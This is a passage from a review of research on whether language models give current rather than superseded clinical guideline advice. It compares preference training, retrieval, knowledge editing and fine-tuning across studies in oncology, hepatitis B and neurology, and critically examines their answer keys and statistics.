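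Search tools gave mixed results on real guideline revisions too. When Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools, its accuracy on current recommendations rose from 79.7% to 85.3%. With Biomni, a biomedical research agent, it fell to 76.6%. For GPT-4.1, neither tool changed the score by more than 1.2 percentage points. In one failure they examined, the search found the correct guideline, but a web search added other documents, and the model answered incorrectly. They attribute the error to conflict between the sources, although one case cannot show how common this is.

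### The guideline as the rater

Retrieval leaves the weights as they are. Preference training changes them, and Wu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = −average of ln σ( β ln[p_new(preferred)/p_ref(preferred)] − β ln[p_new(rejected)/p_ref(rejected)] )

p_ref is the probability that the original model gives an answer, and p_new is the probability after training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β again sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The preferred answer endorses the current recommendation, and the rejected answer endorses the altered one. The two ratios replace a reward model's scores.

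Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred answer became half as likely and the rejected answer one-eighth as likely. Because the loss depends only on how the probability of one answer changes relative to the other, reducing it does not necessarily make the right answer more probable. It is therefore worth checking separately whether the model endorses current advice, as Wu and colleagues did.

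Doctors who rate answers disagree, which limits how far apart a reward model scores two answers. If a guideline determines which answer is preferred, the preference never varies. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so the developer has to decide when to stop training. Wu and colleagues stopped once the model distinguished the current recommendation from the altered one in all 195 pairs.

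The researchers reduced the computation needed for training by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, which at the chosen rank of 8 contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with almost 16.8 million in the full matrix. Two graphics processors were enough for the training. LoRA requires access to the weights, so the researchers could not use it on GPT-4o. Because their computing resources were limited, they trained only Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B.

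The table gives the contradiction ratios for the two models that retrieval had made worse.

| Model | No change | Retrieval | DPO | Retrieval and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.34 | 0.40 | between 0.10 and 0.34 | 0.10 |

For all three trained models, the combination gave the lowest contradiction ratio and the highest average score. The higher average matters because a model could lower its contradiction ratio just by refusing more often.

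DPO alone did little to help Llama-3-8B apply the recommendations it had memorised. The model sorted all 195 pairs correctly, but when the same advice appeared in a patient's story, it still endorsed both versions in 43% of the pairs in which it endorsed at least one.

### The same recommendations in training and testing

The test scenarios presented the trained models with new patients but familiar recommendations, although Wu and colleagues describe the scenarios as independent and the clinical contexts as unseen. Qwen2.5-72B wrote every scenario from one of the 195 pairs that were also used for DPO. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can apply a memorised recommendation to a new patient, not whether it can learn to reject outdated advice in general. To test that, the researchers would have to train on, say, 150 pairs and test on the other 45.

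The overlap also affects the result for retrieval and DPO together. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO may improve how a model uses retrieved text. Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this idea in *HealthContradict*. They gave models health questions with correct, incorrect or contradictory documents, and found that fine-tuned biomedical models are strong partly because they use correct documents while resisting incorrect ones.

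But a narrower explanation fits equally well. The store contained the same recommendations that the models had memorised, so a retrieved passage may have triggered the trained answer. In that case the benefit would disappear for any recommendation outside the 195. Retrieving current recommendations that the model had never trained on would distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does this, the low ratios of 0.10 and 0.26 show only what is possible for a fixed list of recommendations, and a hospital can't assume similar results for medicine as a whole.

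### When the preferred answer becomes the wrong one

A fixed list goes out of date like any other guideline text. Suppose a developer had used this method for gonorrhoea in 2019. The preferred answer would have been 250 mg of ceftriaxone with azithromycin, and a researcher inventing a wrong version might well have written 500 mg without azithromycin. The model would have been trained to reject the regimen that the CDC adopted in December 2020, whereas a model without this training would only have lacked information about the change.

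Reversing the training takes more effort than the training itself. If the first round leaves the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the old answer, the second must change them by a factor of 9,801 to reach 99 to 1 in favour of the new one, compared with a factor of 99 from even odds. A falling loss can also be misleading. If the developer uses the trained model as the new reference, moving the odds from 99 to 1 down to 10 to 1 reduces the loss considerably, but the model still gives the old answer ten times as often as the new one.

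LoRA can avoid this problem because it leaves the original weights frozen. The developer can discard the added weights and train new ones from the original model on a corrected list. Retraining on 195 recommendations takes little computing, but someone first has to notice the revision and correct the list. With tens of thousands of recommendations, finding the affected pairs would probably cost more than the computing.

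The combined system is the most at risk of giving outdated recommendations between a guideline change and the next training run. A hospital can replace a recommendation in its document store within minutes, but the model's weights still favor the old one until it is retrained. The model then receives a new guideline that contradicts its training. If it has also been trained to reject documents that look wrong, it may reject the correct one. Wu and colleagues did not test this, although they could have changed some of the stored recommendations after training and measured which version the model followed.

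### Real guideline versions in 2026

Work from 2026 supplies the real revisions that DriftMedQA lacks, but no published study appears to have repeated the preference training with them. Guan and colleagues tested existing models and search tools, and name fine-tuning as a next step. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) introduces ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 verified revisions, and also tests models without training them. However, it splits the revisions into training and test sets, keeping all versions of a guideline in the same set. Training on one set and testing on the other would avoid the overlap in the study by Wu and colleagues.

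*MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2026) develops the training method without real guideline revisions. It places true and deliberately false medical statements in the context of real patient records, and proposes a variant of DPO that penalizes some mistakes more than others. This could suit guideline changes, since endorsing a withdrawn drug is usually worse than hesitating over a current one. But unlike the false statements in this test, which are permanently false, a superseded recommendation was once correct, and its replacement may also be superseded.

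To test preference training on repeated revisions, researchers would need guidelines with at least three versions. They could train a model to prefer the second version over the first, then introduce the third and measure how much retraining the model needs. Suitable guidelines may be scarce, because many of the 3,411 series that Guan and colleagues assembled contain only one earlier version, and comparing the recommendations requires the full text of every version.

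## Cancer guidelines and an answer key that went out of date

An answer key goes out of date when a guideline changes, as does the list of 195 recommendations that Wu and colleagues trained on. In cancer treatment, experts have measured this by comparing a public test's answers with newer guidelines.

### Questions built from decision trees

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the guidelines of the NCCN, the alliance of US cancer centres. The NCCN presents much of its advice as decision trees. Each tree starts from a diagnosis, branches according to findings such as test results or earlier treatment, and ends in "leaves" that give the next step. The researchers took 55 trees for 17 cancers and had GPT-4o list every path from the start of a tree to a leaf. For each path, a language model invented a patient whose history fits it. Each question asks what to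 do next for that patient and offers all the leaves of the tree as options. The correct answer is the leaf at the end of the patient's path.

This produced 16,000 questions. Six people rated the clinical quality of 500 of them. One was a medical student, and the others came from fields such as epidemiology and stem-cell biology. A model trained on their ratings scored the remaining 15,500, and other models rated the writing. In the end, 7,747 questions passed. These checks could only show that an answer agreed with the guideline at the time.

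The standard prompt contains the patient's story, the question and the options, but not the decision tree, so a model that gives a superseded answer isn't simply following an old guideline in the prompt. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues added the tree to the prompt, and most models improved. Meditron-70B, a medical model, rose from 25.3% to 49.0%. Training on the text of the 55 trees helped much less, raising Qwen3-4B, a small general model, from 47.9% to 48.4%.

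### An audit of the key

The audit comes from Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, an August preprint not yet peer-reviewed. The authors work for Xunfei Healthcare, a Chinese health-technology company, and the paper promotes their own training method. Their experts compared the MedGUIDE answers for two cancers with the latest NCCN guidelines. The answers still agreed with the guidelines for 92.2% of the questions on hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, but for only 43.8% of those on non-small-cell lung cancer. The NCCN updates its liver guideline one to three times a year and its lung guideline four to six times.

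One liver question concerns a 43-year-old man with hepatitis B and cirrhosis who had a tumour treated two years earlier. His ultrasound and blood marker are normal, and the answer is to repeat both in six months. The newer guideline redefines who is at high risk but does not change this step, so the old answer is still right.

A lung cancer question describes a 61-year-old woman with metastatic disease and a mutation in the HER2 gene. The answer was "systemic therapy" but is now "zongertinib or systemic therapy", because the NCCN has added a drug that targets the mutation. The researchers count this as a changed answer, but a doctor who gives systemic therapy still follows the latest guideline. If the audit treated many questions this way, part of the other 56.2% of the lung key is incomplete rather than wrong.

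This example also differs from Li and colleagues' questions. It asks for the best options "according to the latest version" and offers zongertinib, which, according to the preprint, was not in the older guideline's first-line advice. MedGUIDE's options all come from the old trees, so they may not include the current advice at all. Huang and colleagues seem to have rewritten at least some questions, and it is unclear how closely their lung set matches the original.

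### Teaching a small model the 2026 guidelines

The researchers first updated a 2025 version of Qwen3-4B with the 2026 NCCN guidelines so they could test how an outdated answer key affects an updated model. They showed the model a current recommendation and asked whether it was correct. If the model rejected the recommendation, they asked what it would advise instead and how the two differed. Each rejection gave a triplet of the current advice, the model's own non-current answer and the clinical contrast between them.

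Building the material from the model's own errors concentrates training on what it doesn't know. But the model's wrong answer may be something no guideline ever recommended, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Their instructions for writing the training questions still call this answer the "outdated standard", so the training could teach the model that it was once recommended, along with the correct new advice.

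Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the triplets into patient cases in four formats, with 2,530 training items in each. In short-answer items, the model being trained explains what to do for one patient and why. In fill-in-the-blank items, it supplies one missing drug, threshold or decision. In multiple-selection items, it picks every correct option for one patient. In matching items, it assigns an answer to each of two or more patients from a shared list of options. The right treatment for one patient is a plausible wrong answer for another, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the cases.

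Reviewers with clinical or biomedical expertise checked a 10% sample after each round of writing, and 94.8% of the last sample passed. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each format. They trained the copies to imitate the written answers and did not use pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Cancer staging as the current test

To test models against a current answer key, the team built SEER-Bench from the records of SEER, the US cancer registry programme. Gemini turned each coded record into a patient's story and left out one piece of information about the cancer's stage, the standard description of how far it has spread. The model being tested has to work out the missing piece, such as lymph-node involvement or the overall stage, and the correct answers come from the registry. Physicians discarded 1,208 of the 3,200 candidate cases, leaving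 1,992 that cover 16 types of cancer.

One case describes a 70-year-old man with a 9 cm kidney tumour that has grown into the kidney's main vein. Size alone would suggest stage II, but the invasion makes it stage III. Three of the four copies gave the right stage. The copy trained on fill-in-the-blank questions relied on the size and gave the wrong stage, and its explanation was the longest of the four.

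The table shows the percentage of correct answers for liver and lung cancer on both tests.

| Training format | SEER-Bench, liver | SEER-Bench, lung | MedGUIDE, liver (key 92.2% current) | MedGUIDE, lung (key 43.8% current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 63.9 | 44.8 | 63.1 | 32.7 |
| Matching | 80.8 | 58.4 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| Multiple selection | 78.6 | 56.5 | 72.6 | 24.7 |
| Fill in the blank | 72.3 | 55.1 | 66.4 | 28.7 |
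| Short answer | 74.2 | 53.2 | 67.9 | 26.8 |

After training in the matching format, Qwen3-4B rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on the lung cases from SEER-Bench but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the MedGUIDE lung questions. The same copy gained 19 points on the MedGUIDE liver questions, which are of the same kind but have an answer key that is still mostly right. That gain is the best evidence that the lower lung score does not mean the training made the model worse.

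Successful updating still can't fully explain the falling lung score. A perfectly current model would agree with the old key wherever the key is still right, and would score about 43.8%. The matching copy scored 20.6 points lower. If the audit covers the questions that the models answered, this copy must have missed at least 47% of the questions whose key is still valid. The 9.5-point fall may include both outdated answers that the model rightly gave up and valid ones that it lost. Separate scores for the two groups of questions would show whether it does, but the preprint gives only the total.

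The two lung tests also require different answers, a stage in one and the next step in care in the other. The "current" staging key may itself be out of date, because the registry release covers 2000 to 2023 and the rules for staging lung cancer changed on 1 January 2025. In an example from the preprint's appendix, a patient has a 3.5 cm tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. Under the old rules this is stage IIIA, for which surgery after drug treatment is an option. Under the new rules it is stage IIIB, for which doctors more often choose chemotherapy and radiotherapy without an operation. The physicians checked every case against the latest guideline, so they may have discarded those in which the two editions differ. The lung key would then be correct, but the test would no longer contain the changes it was meant to detect.

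The researchers' breakdown suggests that this is close to what happened. They classified only 2.5% of the SEER-Bench cases, about 50, as ones whose answer would change under an earlier staging rule. Qwen3-4B got 56% of these right before training and 62% after training in the matching format, or 31 cases instead of 28. Most of the improvement on SEER-Bench therefore shows that the model became better at staging cancer, and is weak evidence about whether it replaced an old rule with a new one.

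### Whether the matching format is better

Across all the SEER-Bench cases, the score rose from 57.6% to 64.8% with matching questions and to between 61.5% and 62.7% with the other formats. Each of the other formats therefore produced more than half of the gain seen with matching questions. Matching questions scored 2.1 points higher than short answers (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.9). That interval reflects the choice of test cases but not the variation between training runs.

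A matching item contains 2.7 patients on average, so this copy also saw more cases in training. To test whether that mattered, the team expanded the other formats to the same number of cases, which took about 2.7 times as much training text. Short answers then reached 63.4%, so seeing more cases explains some of the lead. When the researchers instead grouped unrelated patients in the matching questions, the matching copy scored 62.5%, which supports their view that comparing similar cases helps.

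The researchers report the same pattern for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, but these results are hard to accept as independent confirmation. In the Llama table, 42 of the 45 values equal the corresponding Qwen value plus a constant for that column. On SEER-Bench, for example, all nine versions of Llama score exactly 0.4 points higher than their Qwen counterparts. Two separately trained models would hardly differ so regularly. This may only be a mistake in preparing the table, but until the researchers explain it, the evidence for the format rests on the Qwen models, and the preprint's other figures deserve some caution too.

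### The old key as a reward

If a developer gave a model one point for every answer that matches the old lung key, a model that always gave current advice would average about 0.44 points per question, while one that reproduced the old guideline perfectly would average 1. The original Qwen3-4B would average 0.33 and its updated copy 0.23. Even with no further training, a developer choosing between the two by this score would release the original.

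Further training on the outdated key would undo the update. On a question whose answer has changed, the old answer scores 1 and the current one 0, so by the formula for reward training, the odds of the old answer grow by a factor of exp(1/β). If a model gives the current answer 90% of the time, training on this key raises the probability of the old answer from 10% to 45% at β = 0.5, and to more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

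Huang and colleagues did not train a model on the old key, so this remains a calculation. In the closest experiment, by Ye and colleagues, a model rewarded for matching faulty labels did worse than a copy rewarded for matching corrected ones. Those faults came from machine errors, but training would reward a model for matching outdated answers in the same way.

The harm would also vary by cancer. Training on MedGUIDE's liver questions would reward current advice more than nine times in ten, while training on its lung questions would mostly reward outdated answers. An average over all 17 cancers could still look acceptable. Nobody has published an audit of the other 15 cancers.

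### High scores on outdated questions

Some of the largest models scored very well on the old lung key, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.1% and GPT-5.4 at 82.1%. At most 43.8 of Gemini's 85.1 points can come from questions whose keyed answers still agree with the guideline. At least 41.3 points must therefore come from questions whose keyed answers are out of date, so Gemini gave the old answer to at least 73% of those questions. The minimum is 68% for GPT-5.4 and only 12% for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 50.6%.

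This arithmetic holds only if the audit and the scores cover the same questions, which they may not. Twelve of the 18 published lung scores are possible with 168 questions (39 out of 168 is 23.2%, for instance), but no whole number out of 168 gives 43.8%. The experts may have audited a larger or smaller set.

Even if the sets match, an old answer is weak evidence that a model has outdated information. If the current advice is missing from the options, even an up-to-date model has to choose something else, and the old answer may be the best one left. Where the new guideline only adds an alternative, as in the HER2 question, the old answer still describes good care. MedGUIDE has been public since May 2025, so newer models may have learned its answers. Gemini also graded all the MedGUIDE answers, including its own.

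Gemini also had the second-highest SEER-Bench score among the large models, 65.6%. Gemini's high score on the old key doesn't establish that the model gives outdated advice in ordinary use, but it does mean that a developer couldn't use this key to check.

### Retrieval and knowledge editing

The researchers compared their training with four other ways of updating Qwen3-4B. Two use retrieval. The basic system adds the three closest passages to the prompt, while CARE compresses the retrieved text into a few learned internal signals. The other two use knowledge editing, which aims to change what a model answers about one fact without changing anything else. AlphaEdit alters the weights in a few layers (five of 36 in this study). RECIPE leaves the weights unchanged and attaches a short learned prompt to questions about the edited fact.

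To measure side effects, they used HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test based on real conversations with clinicians.

| Update | SEER-Bench, correct stage (%) | SEER-Bench, correct stage and reasoning (%) | HealthBench Professional (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 50.7 | 0.247 |
| Matching questions | 64.8 | 59.6 | 0.263 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6 | 47.2 | 0.177 |
| CARE | 60.0 | 52.0 | 0.195 |
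| RECIPE | 63.8 | 49.2 | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.9 | 48.0 | 0.087 |

RECIPE's staging score came within a point of the score on the matching questions, but its score for correct reasoning fell and it lost 60% of its HealthBench Professional score. AlphaEdit lost 65% of that score and barely improved on staging. A developer who checked only whether the edited model gave the right stage would have judged RECIPE a success.

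AlphaEdit scored 20.8% on the outdated lung key, lower than the matching copy, but its score on the liver questions also fell, from 63.1% to 55.7%. A low score on an outdated key can therefore come from a damaged model as well as from one that is up to date.

The losses with retrieval are probably weaker evidence about retrieval in general. Clinicians ask about every field of medicine, and three passages from cancer guidelines would be irrelevant to most of their questions. Adding them anyway could make a small model's answers worse. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by searching only when its stored documents cover the subject of the question.

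### Fine-tuning services in 2024

Many developers can't edit a model's weights because the company that owns the model keeps them private. Some companies sell fine-tuning instead, where customers upload example questions and answers and get back a customised model. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether this could teach revised guidelines to five models from OpenAI and Google. All five are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

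The three Stanford University researchers collected 125 recent changes from services that summarise new evidence for doctors. For each, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a direct question and a short patient case that required the same knowledge. The researchers trained each model on 50 direct questions that it had not answered in line with the revised guideline, then tested it on those questions and the matching cases.

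GPT-4o mini learned 96% of the direct answers but got 54% of the patient cases right. GPT-4o scored 72% on the direct answers and 30% on the cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60% and 36%. Google's two Gemini 1.5 models got 16% and 22% of the cases right, and they had hardly learned the direct answers either. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Wu, Wu and Zou tested the models after different amounts of training and reported the best result.

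One of their examples concerns the vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus. The age for routine vaccination of healthy adults had risen from 60 to 75. After training, GPT-4o correctly gave the new age when asked, but it still used the old one when deciding a case. It recommended the vaccine to a healthy 72-year-old woman who asked about it, on the grounds that the advice applied from the age of 60.

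This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues got better results with patient cases and explained answers than Li and colleagues got with the bare text of decision trees. The studies used different tests and different versions of Qwen3-4B, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A drug that left the guideline

The facts that supported a recommendation may still be true after a guideline body withdraws it. Huang and colleagues give the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for advanced cancer of the bladder and urinary tract. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended that doctors consider it for patients whose cancer had progressed after platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy. The guideline reported that tumours responded in 27% of previously treated patients and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted the drug accelerated approval, which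 allows sales before trials have confirmed a benefit.

Confirmatory evidence was then negative, and the drug lost its FDA indication for this cancer. The association removed its recommendation in 2025, although the new guideline still describes the drug's history. A model could therefore recommend sacituzumab with an accurate response rate and a genuine reference to the 2024 guideline, but omit what happened afterwards. The patient would risk severe diarrhoea and a dangerous fall in white blood cells for no confirmed gain in survival. The researchers offer this as an illustration and do not report asking any model about the drug.

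Withdrawals also complicate rebuilding an outdated answer key. MedGUIDE would be fairly easy to rebuild because each question follows a known path through a decision tree, so a developer could rerun the process whenever the NCCN publishes a new version, which for lung cancer would be every two or three months. But if all the options come from the new tree, a withdrawn drug no longer appears in the test, and the test can't detect a model that would still prescribe it. The new questions would have to keep the old answer as a wrong option, as TempoMed-Bench does.

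## The 2024 WHO hepatitis B guideline and giving the model the new text

Developers can also supply the new guideline with the question instead of changing the model's weights. On 29 March 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a new guideline on chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection that can scar the liver and cause liver cancer. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, tested this approach with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 3 and 4 April, when the model's training text almost certainly did not include the new advice. They wrote five cases meant to have different answers under the 2015 and 2024 versions, then compared GPT-4's advice with and without the 2024 text.

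### One patient under both versions

In one case, GPT-4 had to decide whether WHO recommends treating a 36-year-old man. His blood contains 3,000 international units of viral DNA per millilitre (IU/mL) and a high level of ALT, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release.

WHO's *Guidelines for the prevention, care and treatment* (2015) recommended antiviral drugs for adults without cirrhosis (the most advanced liver scarring), particularly those over 30, if their ALT was persistently abnormal and their viral DNA exceeded 20,000 IU/mL. The man is old enough and his ALT is high, but his viral DNA is less than a sixth of that threshold, so he doesn't qualify under the 2015 guideline. WHO's *Guidelines for the prevention, diagnosis, care and treatment* (2024) lowered the threshold to 2,000 IU/mL for people with an ALT above 30 units per litre for men or 19 for women, so he qualifies under the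 new guideline.

In 2015, the man might have qualified for treatment if his viral DNA test had been unavailable, because persistently abnormal ALT was then enough. WHO has kept this rule. It now also strongly recommends treatment for adults with viral DNA above 2,000 IU/mL and a high ALT, but it rates the evidence as high-certainty only above 20,000 IU/mL. Between 2,000 and 20,000 IU/mL, the range that includes this patient, it rates the evidence as low-certainty.

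WHO estimates that its 2015 treatment criteria covered about 8–15% of people with chronic hepatitis B and that the 2024 criteria cover at least half. Based on its estimate of 253 million infected people in 2022, the number eligible for treatment rises from 20–38 million to at least 127 million. If a model repeated the 2015 criteria, its answer for many of the newly eligible patients would be that they don't need treatment.

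### GPT-4 with and without the guideline

GPT-4 answered each question twice, first without the 2024 guideline and then with the complete text attached as a PDF. Seven physicians, five of them still in specialist training, judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline. They found agreement in 18 of 35 judgements (51%) without the text and 32 of 35 (91%) with it.

The 51% is surprisingly high for cases designed to separate the two versions. Siepmann and colleagues write that GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 guideline when given no text, but a model that always did so should have scored close to zero. Some cases separate the versions poorly. Two ask whether to treat a patient, and the new answer to both is yes, so a model that tends to agree would get them right. A third asks about drugs for a man with osteoporosis and impaired kidneys. Entecavir is an option in both versions, alongside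 a lower dose of tenofovir in 2015 and a newer form of tenofovir in 2024, so a physician could reasonably accept "entecavir" as current. The broader criteria were also not entirely new, since the Chinese Medical Association had already extended treatment in 2022 to people with any detectable virus and abnormal liver enzymes.

The physicians often disagreed about whether an answer matched the guideline (agreement coefficient 0.52, where 1 is perfect). In the lowest-rated case, a pregnant woman lives where neither of the tests that normally guide preventive treatment is available. WHO now recommends tenofovir in this situation, but its policy brief calls the recommendation "conditional" in the overview and "strong" in the full list. The researchers' answer key uses the weaker wording, "may be considered", and their raters were meant to count a wrong recommendation strength as an error. GPT-4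 could therefore have lost marks for calling the recommendation "strong", as WHO's full list does.

Ten answers is also a very small sample. The average rating rose in all five cases. If each case were equally likely to get better or worse, this would happen by chance one time in 32, which matches the published p-value of 0.031. Counting the equally extreme result in which all five get worse would double the p-value to 0.0625, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

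The researchers also asked for the second answer in the same chat as the first. Repeating a question can prompt a model to change its answer, and they did not compare the results with asking GPT-4 twice without the PDF. Still, repetition alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 51% to 91%, because GPT-4 had no obvious source for the new details other than the PDF.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a model with a later training cutoff may know the 2,000 IU/mL threshold without being given the new guideline. The result is best read as evidence of what a model could do when someone gave it the right document a few days after a revision.

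### Finding the current version

A chatbot with search has to find the guideline, pick the current version, and rely on it even when its training or an older page gives a different answer. The researchers did most of this for the model by attaching the file. Siepmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test conflicting sources and may have overstated the benefit as a result.

Retrieval systems usually fetch passages rather than whole documents, so finding the right document isn't always enough. WHO's 2024 policy brief still mentions 20,000 IU/mL in several places. One passage gives it as the previous treatment threshold, and another as a current criterion for regular liver cancer checks in people over 40. A system that fetched only the cancer passage for the 36-year-old could wrongly apply that figure as the treatment threshold.

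Old versions also stay online, sometimes with misleading labels. An August 2026 copy of an online database of guideline recommendations lists the 20,000 IU/mL rule from WHO's 2015 guideline as "Maintained" and "Strong". The 2,000 IU/mL rule has a separate entry, credited to WHO (2024) and labelled "New". "Maintained" may refer only to the recommendation's history, but a model that retrieved only this entry could reasonably treat the old threshold as still in force. Choosing the most recently updated page would not prevent this mistake, and neither would searching only official sites, since WHO's own website has a page for the 2015 guideline.

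A model then has to weigh retrieved text against what it learned in training, and it should not always favour either one. If GPT-4 had always relied on its training, giving it the PDF would have changed nothing. But if a newer model that has learned the 2,000 IU/mL threshold always follows retrieved text, the 2015 entry will make its answer worse. The right choice depends on who issued each recommendation, when, and for which patients, and a short search result may omit any of these details. *Memory vs. Context?* found that models tend to stick to memorised answers on common subjects, which can make the choice harder here because the old threshold stood for nine years and probably appears in a lot of training text.

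### Stored guidelines and web search in neurology

Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, compared models that retrieved text from documents or online with models that had no retrieval. They wrote 130 questions about 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines, half of them direct questions and half describing a patient. Each system answered every question four times, and neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it.

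GPT-4o alone gave correct answers 60% of the time and wrong ones 12% of the time. With a searchable store of the 13 guidelines, it was correct 87% of the time and wrong 4%. A Llama 3.1 model with web search was correct 67% of the time and wrong 11%, which was not significantly better than GPT-4o alone.

This does not show that stored documents are better than the web, because the two systems used different models. The store also contained only the guidelines behind the questions, so it was unlikely to return an older version. Web search may have an advantage for recent revisions, since GPT-4o's unaided answers tended to get worse on newer guidelines while the web-connected model's answers improved.

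Masanneck and colleagues list typical errors and trace each to the model or to retrieval. One unaided answer referred to a 2010 protocol for determining brain death that no longer matches the academy's guidance. Another gave the required body temperature as 32°C instead of 36°C, a dangerous mistake because severe cold can make a living patient appear brain-dead. Access to the current guideline might have prevented both errors.

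Some failures were specific to retrieval. In one answer, the model merged contradictory guidelines on how to investigate a small opening between the heart's upper chambers that can contribute to strokes. In another, it repeated an outdated dosage threshold from a retrieved passage. In a third, it gave no medical content and replied that the retrieved guideline "looks good" and needed no further input, as if asked to review the document.

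Both retrieval systems did worse on patient cases than on direct questions. GPT-4o with the stored guidelines answered 92% of direct questions correctly, compared with 82% of cases. The researchers suggest that patient cases share less wording with the guideline, which makes the right passage harder to find. A test that uses the guideline's vocabulary may therefore overstate a retrieval system's accuracy, since few patients describe themselves in those terms.

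### Search tools and changed recommendations

Neither the hepatitis study nor the neurology study made the system choose among many versions of a guideline. Guan and colleagues came closer when they tested the search tools ToolUniverse and Biomni on TempoMed-Bench. The table compares their results for current guidance with those of the two earlier studies. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the change in the number of answers that were not correct.

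| Model and test | Source of the guideline text | Correct without it (%) | Correct with it (%) | Change in errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hepatitis B | Researchers attached it | 51 | 91 | −82 |
| GPT-4o, neurology | Search of 13 stored guidelines | 60 | 87 | −66 |
| GPT-5, TempoMed-Bench | ToolUniverse | 79.7 | 85.3 | −28 |
| GPT-5, TempoMed-Bench | Biomni | 79.7 | 76.6 | +16 |
| GPT-4.1, TempoMed-Bench | ToolUniverse | 78.1 | 76.9 | +5 |
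| GPT-4.1, TempoMed-Bench | Biomni | 78.1 | 79.2 | −5 |

Retrieval removed fewer errors when the system had to do more of the searching. Finding and choosing the right version of a guideline may be the main difficulty, but the studies also used different models and questions. A strong model's remaining errors may be harder to correct, and some may come from flawed questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current chatbots with search may do considerably better.

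The drop with Biomni is weak evidence that the tool made GPT-5's answers worse. With 721 questions, chance could produce a difference of about three points. The 79.7% baseline, unlike the 70.7% in the benchmark's main results, also probably excludes the 11.4% of answers that were invalid or "I don't know". If search led GPT-5 to answer all of those questions and it got half of them right, it would have more correct answers than before, but its score would fall from 79.7% to 76.4%, almost exactly its score with Biomni. To rule this out, Guan and colleagues would need to publish the number of unanswered questions with each tool.

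ToolUniverse helped GPT-5 most with questions about superseded guidelines, where accuracy rose from 37.7% to 51.9%. These questions name the organisation and the year, which makes the search more specific.

### When the right guideline was not enough

Guan and colleagues publish the record of the failed search that they blame mainly on conflicting documents. The question was about a 2022 Spanish guideline on gastrointestinal stromal tumours, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. The searches were about how to monitor patients who have finished preventive treatment with the drug imatinib.

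The record suggests another explanation. The model searched PubMed's guidelines and found nothing. It then searched the web and found several pages for the right guideline, from 2022, and a 2023 guideline from one of the two groups that wrote it. Another search found only a general review. The model then fetched the 2022 guideline's PubMed entry, whose abstract mentions the benefits of imatinib-type drugs and the value of specialist centres but gives no follow-up schedule. Two more web searches returned short extracts, some from the group's 2017 and 2023 guidelines.

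Nothing in the record indicates that the model opened the full text of the guideline. The extracts from the other versions concern clinical trials and preventive treatment, and none gives a competing follow-up schedule. The only sign of an answer is a garbled fragment about closer monitoring in the two years after imatinib. The model may have found the guideline without reading the relevant part.

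The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If conflicting documents caused the error, the system should discard other versions of the guideline before the model answers. If the recommendation was missing from the model's input, the model needs a tool that opens the full document. Removing the web search would then make matters worse, because that search located the guideline. Researchers could separate the causes by giving the model the full 2022 text, first alone and then with the 2017 and 2023 versions.

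### Searching ahead of a revision

A search can also find new evidence before a guideline panel has decided what to do about it. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) tested how models interpret such evidence.

They used Onkopedia's guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. Onkopedia is the guideline portal of the cancer societies of the German-speaking countries. In August 2025, they gave the 2021 version to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, both with live web search, and asked the models to update it using evidence published since that version. The official revision appeared that October. Its authors had kept their drafts confidential, so the models could not have copied it.

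Two specialists identified 30 substantive changes in the official revision and gave the models half a point for each partial match. OpenAI's model fully predicted 11 changes, partly predicted 2 and missed 17, for a score of 40%. Gemini scored 36.7%. A third doctor, who did not know which model had written which proposal, gave them similar scores of 38.3% and 35%.

The models did best on changes that left a clear public record. OpenAI's model predicted all three changes to the classification of these lymphomas, and both models found the five-year survival results of a major drug trial. Neither model predicted any of the four changes to radiotherapy. Both scored only 10% on diagnosis and staging, where they missed a change in the role of PET/CT scans.

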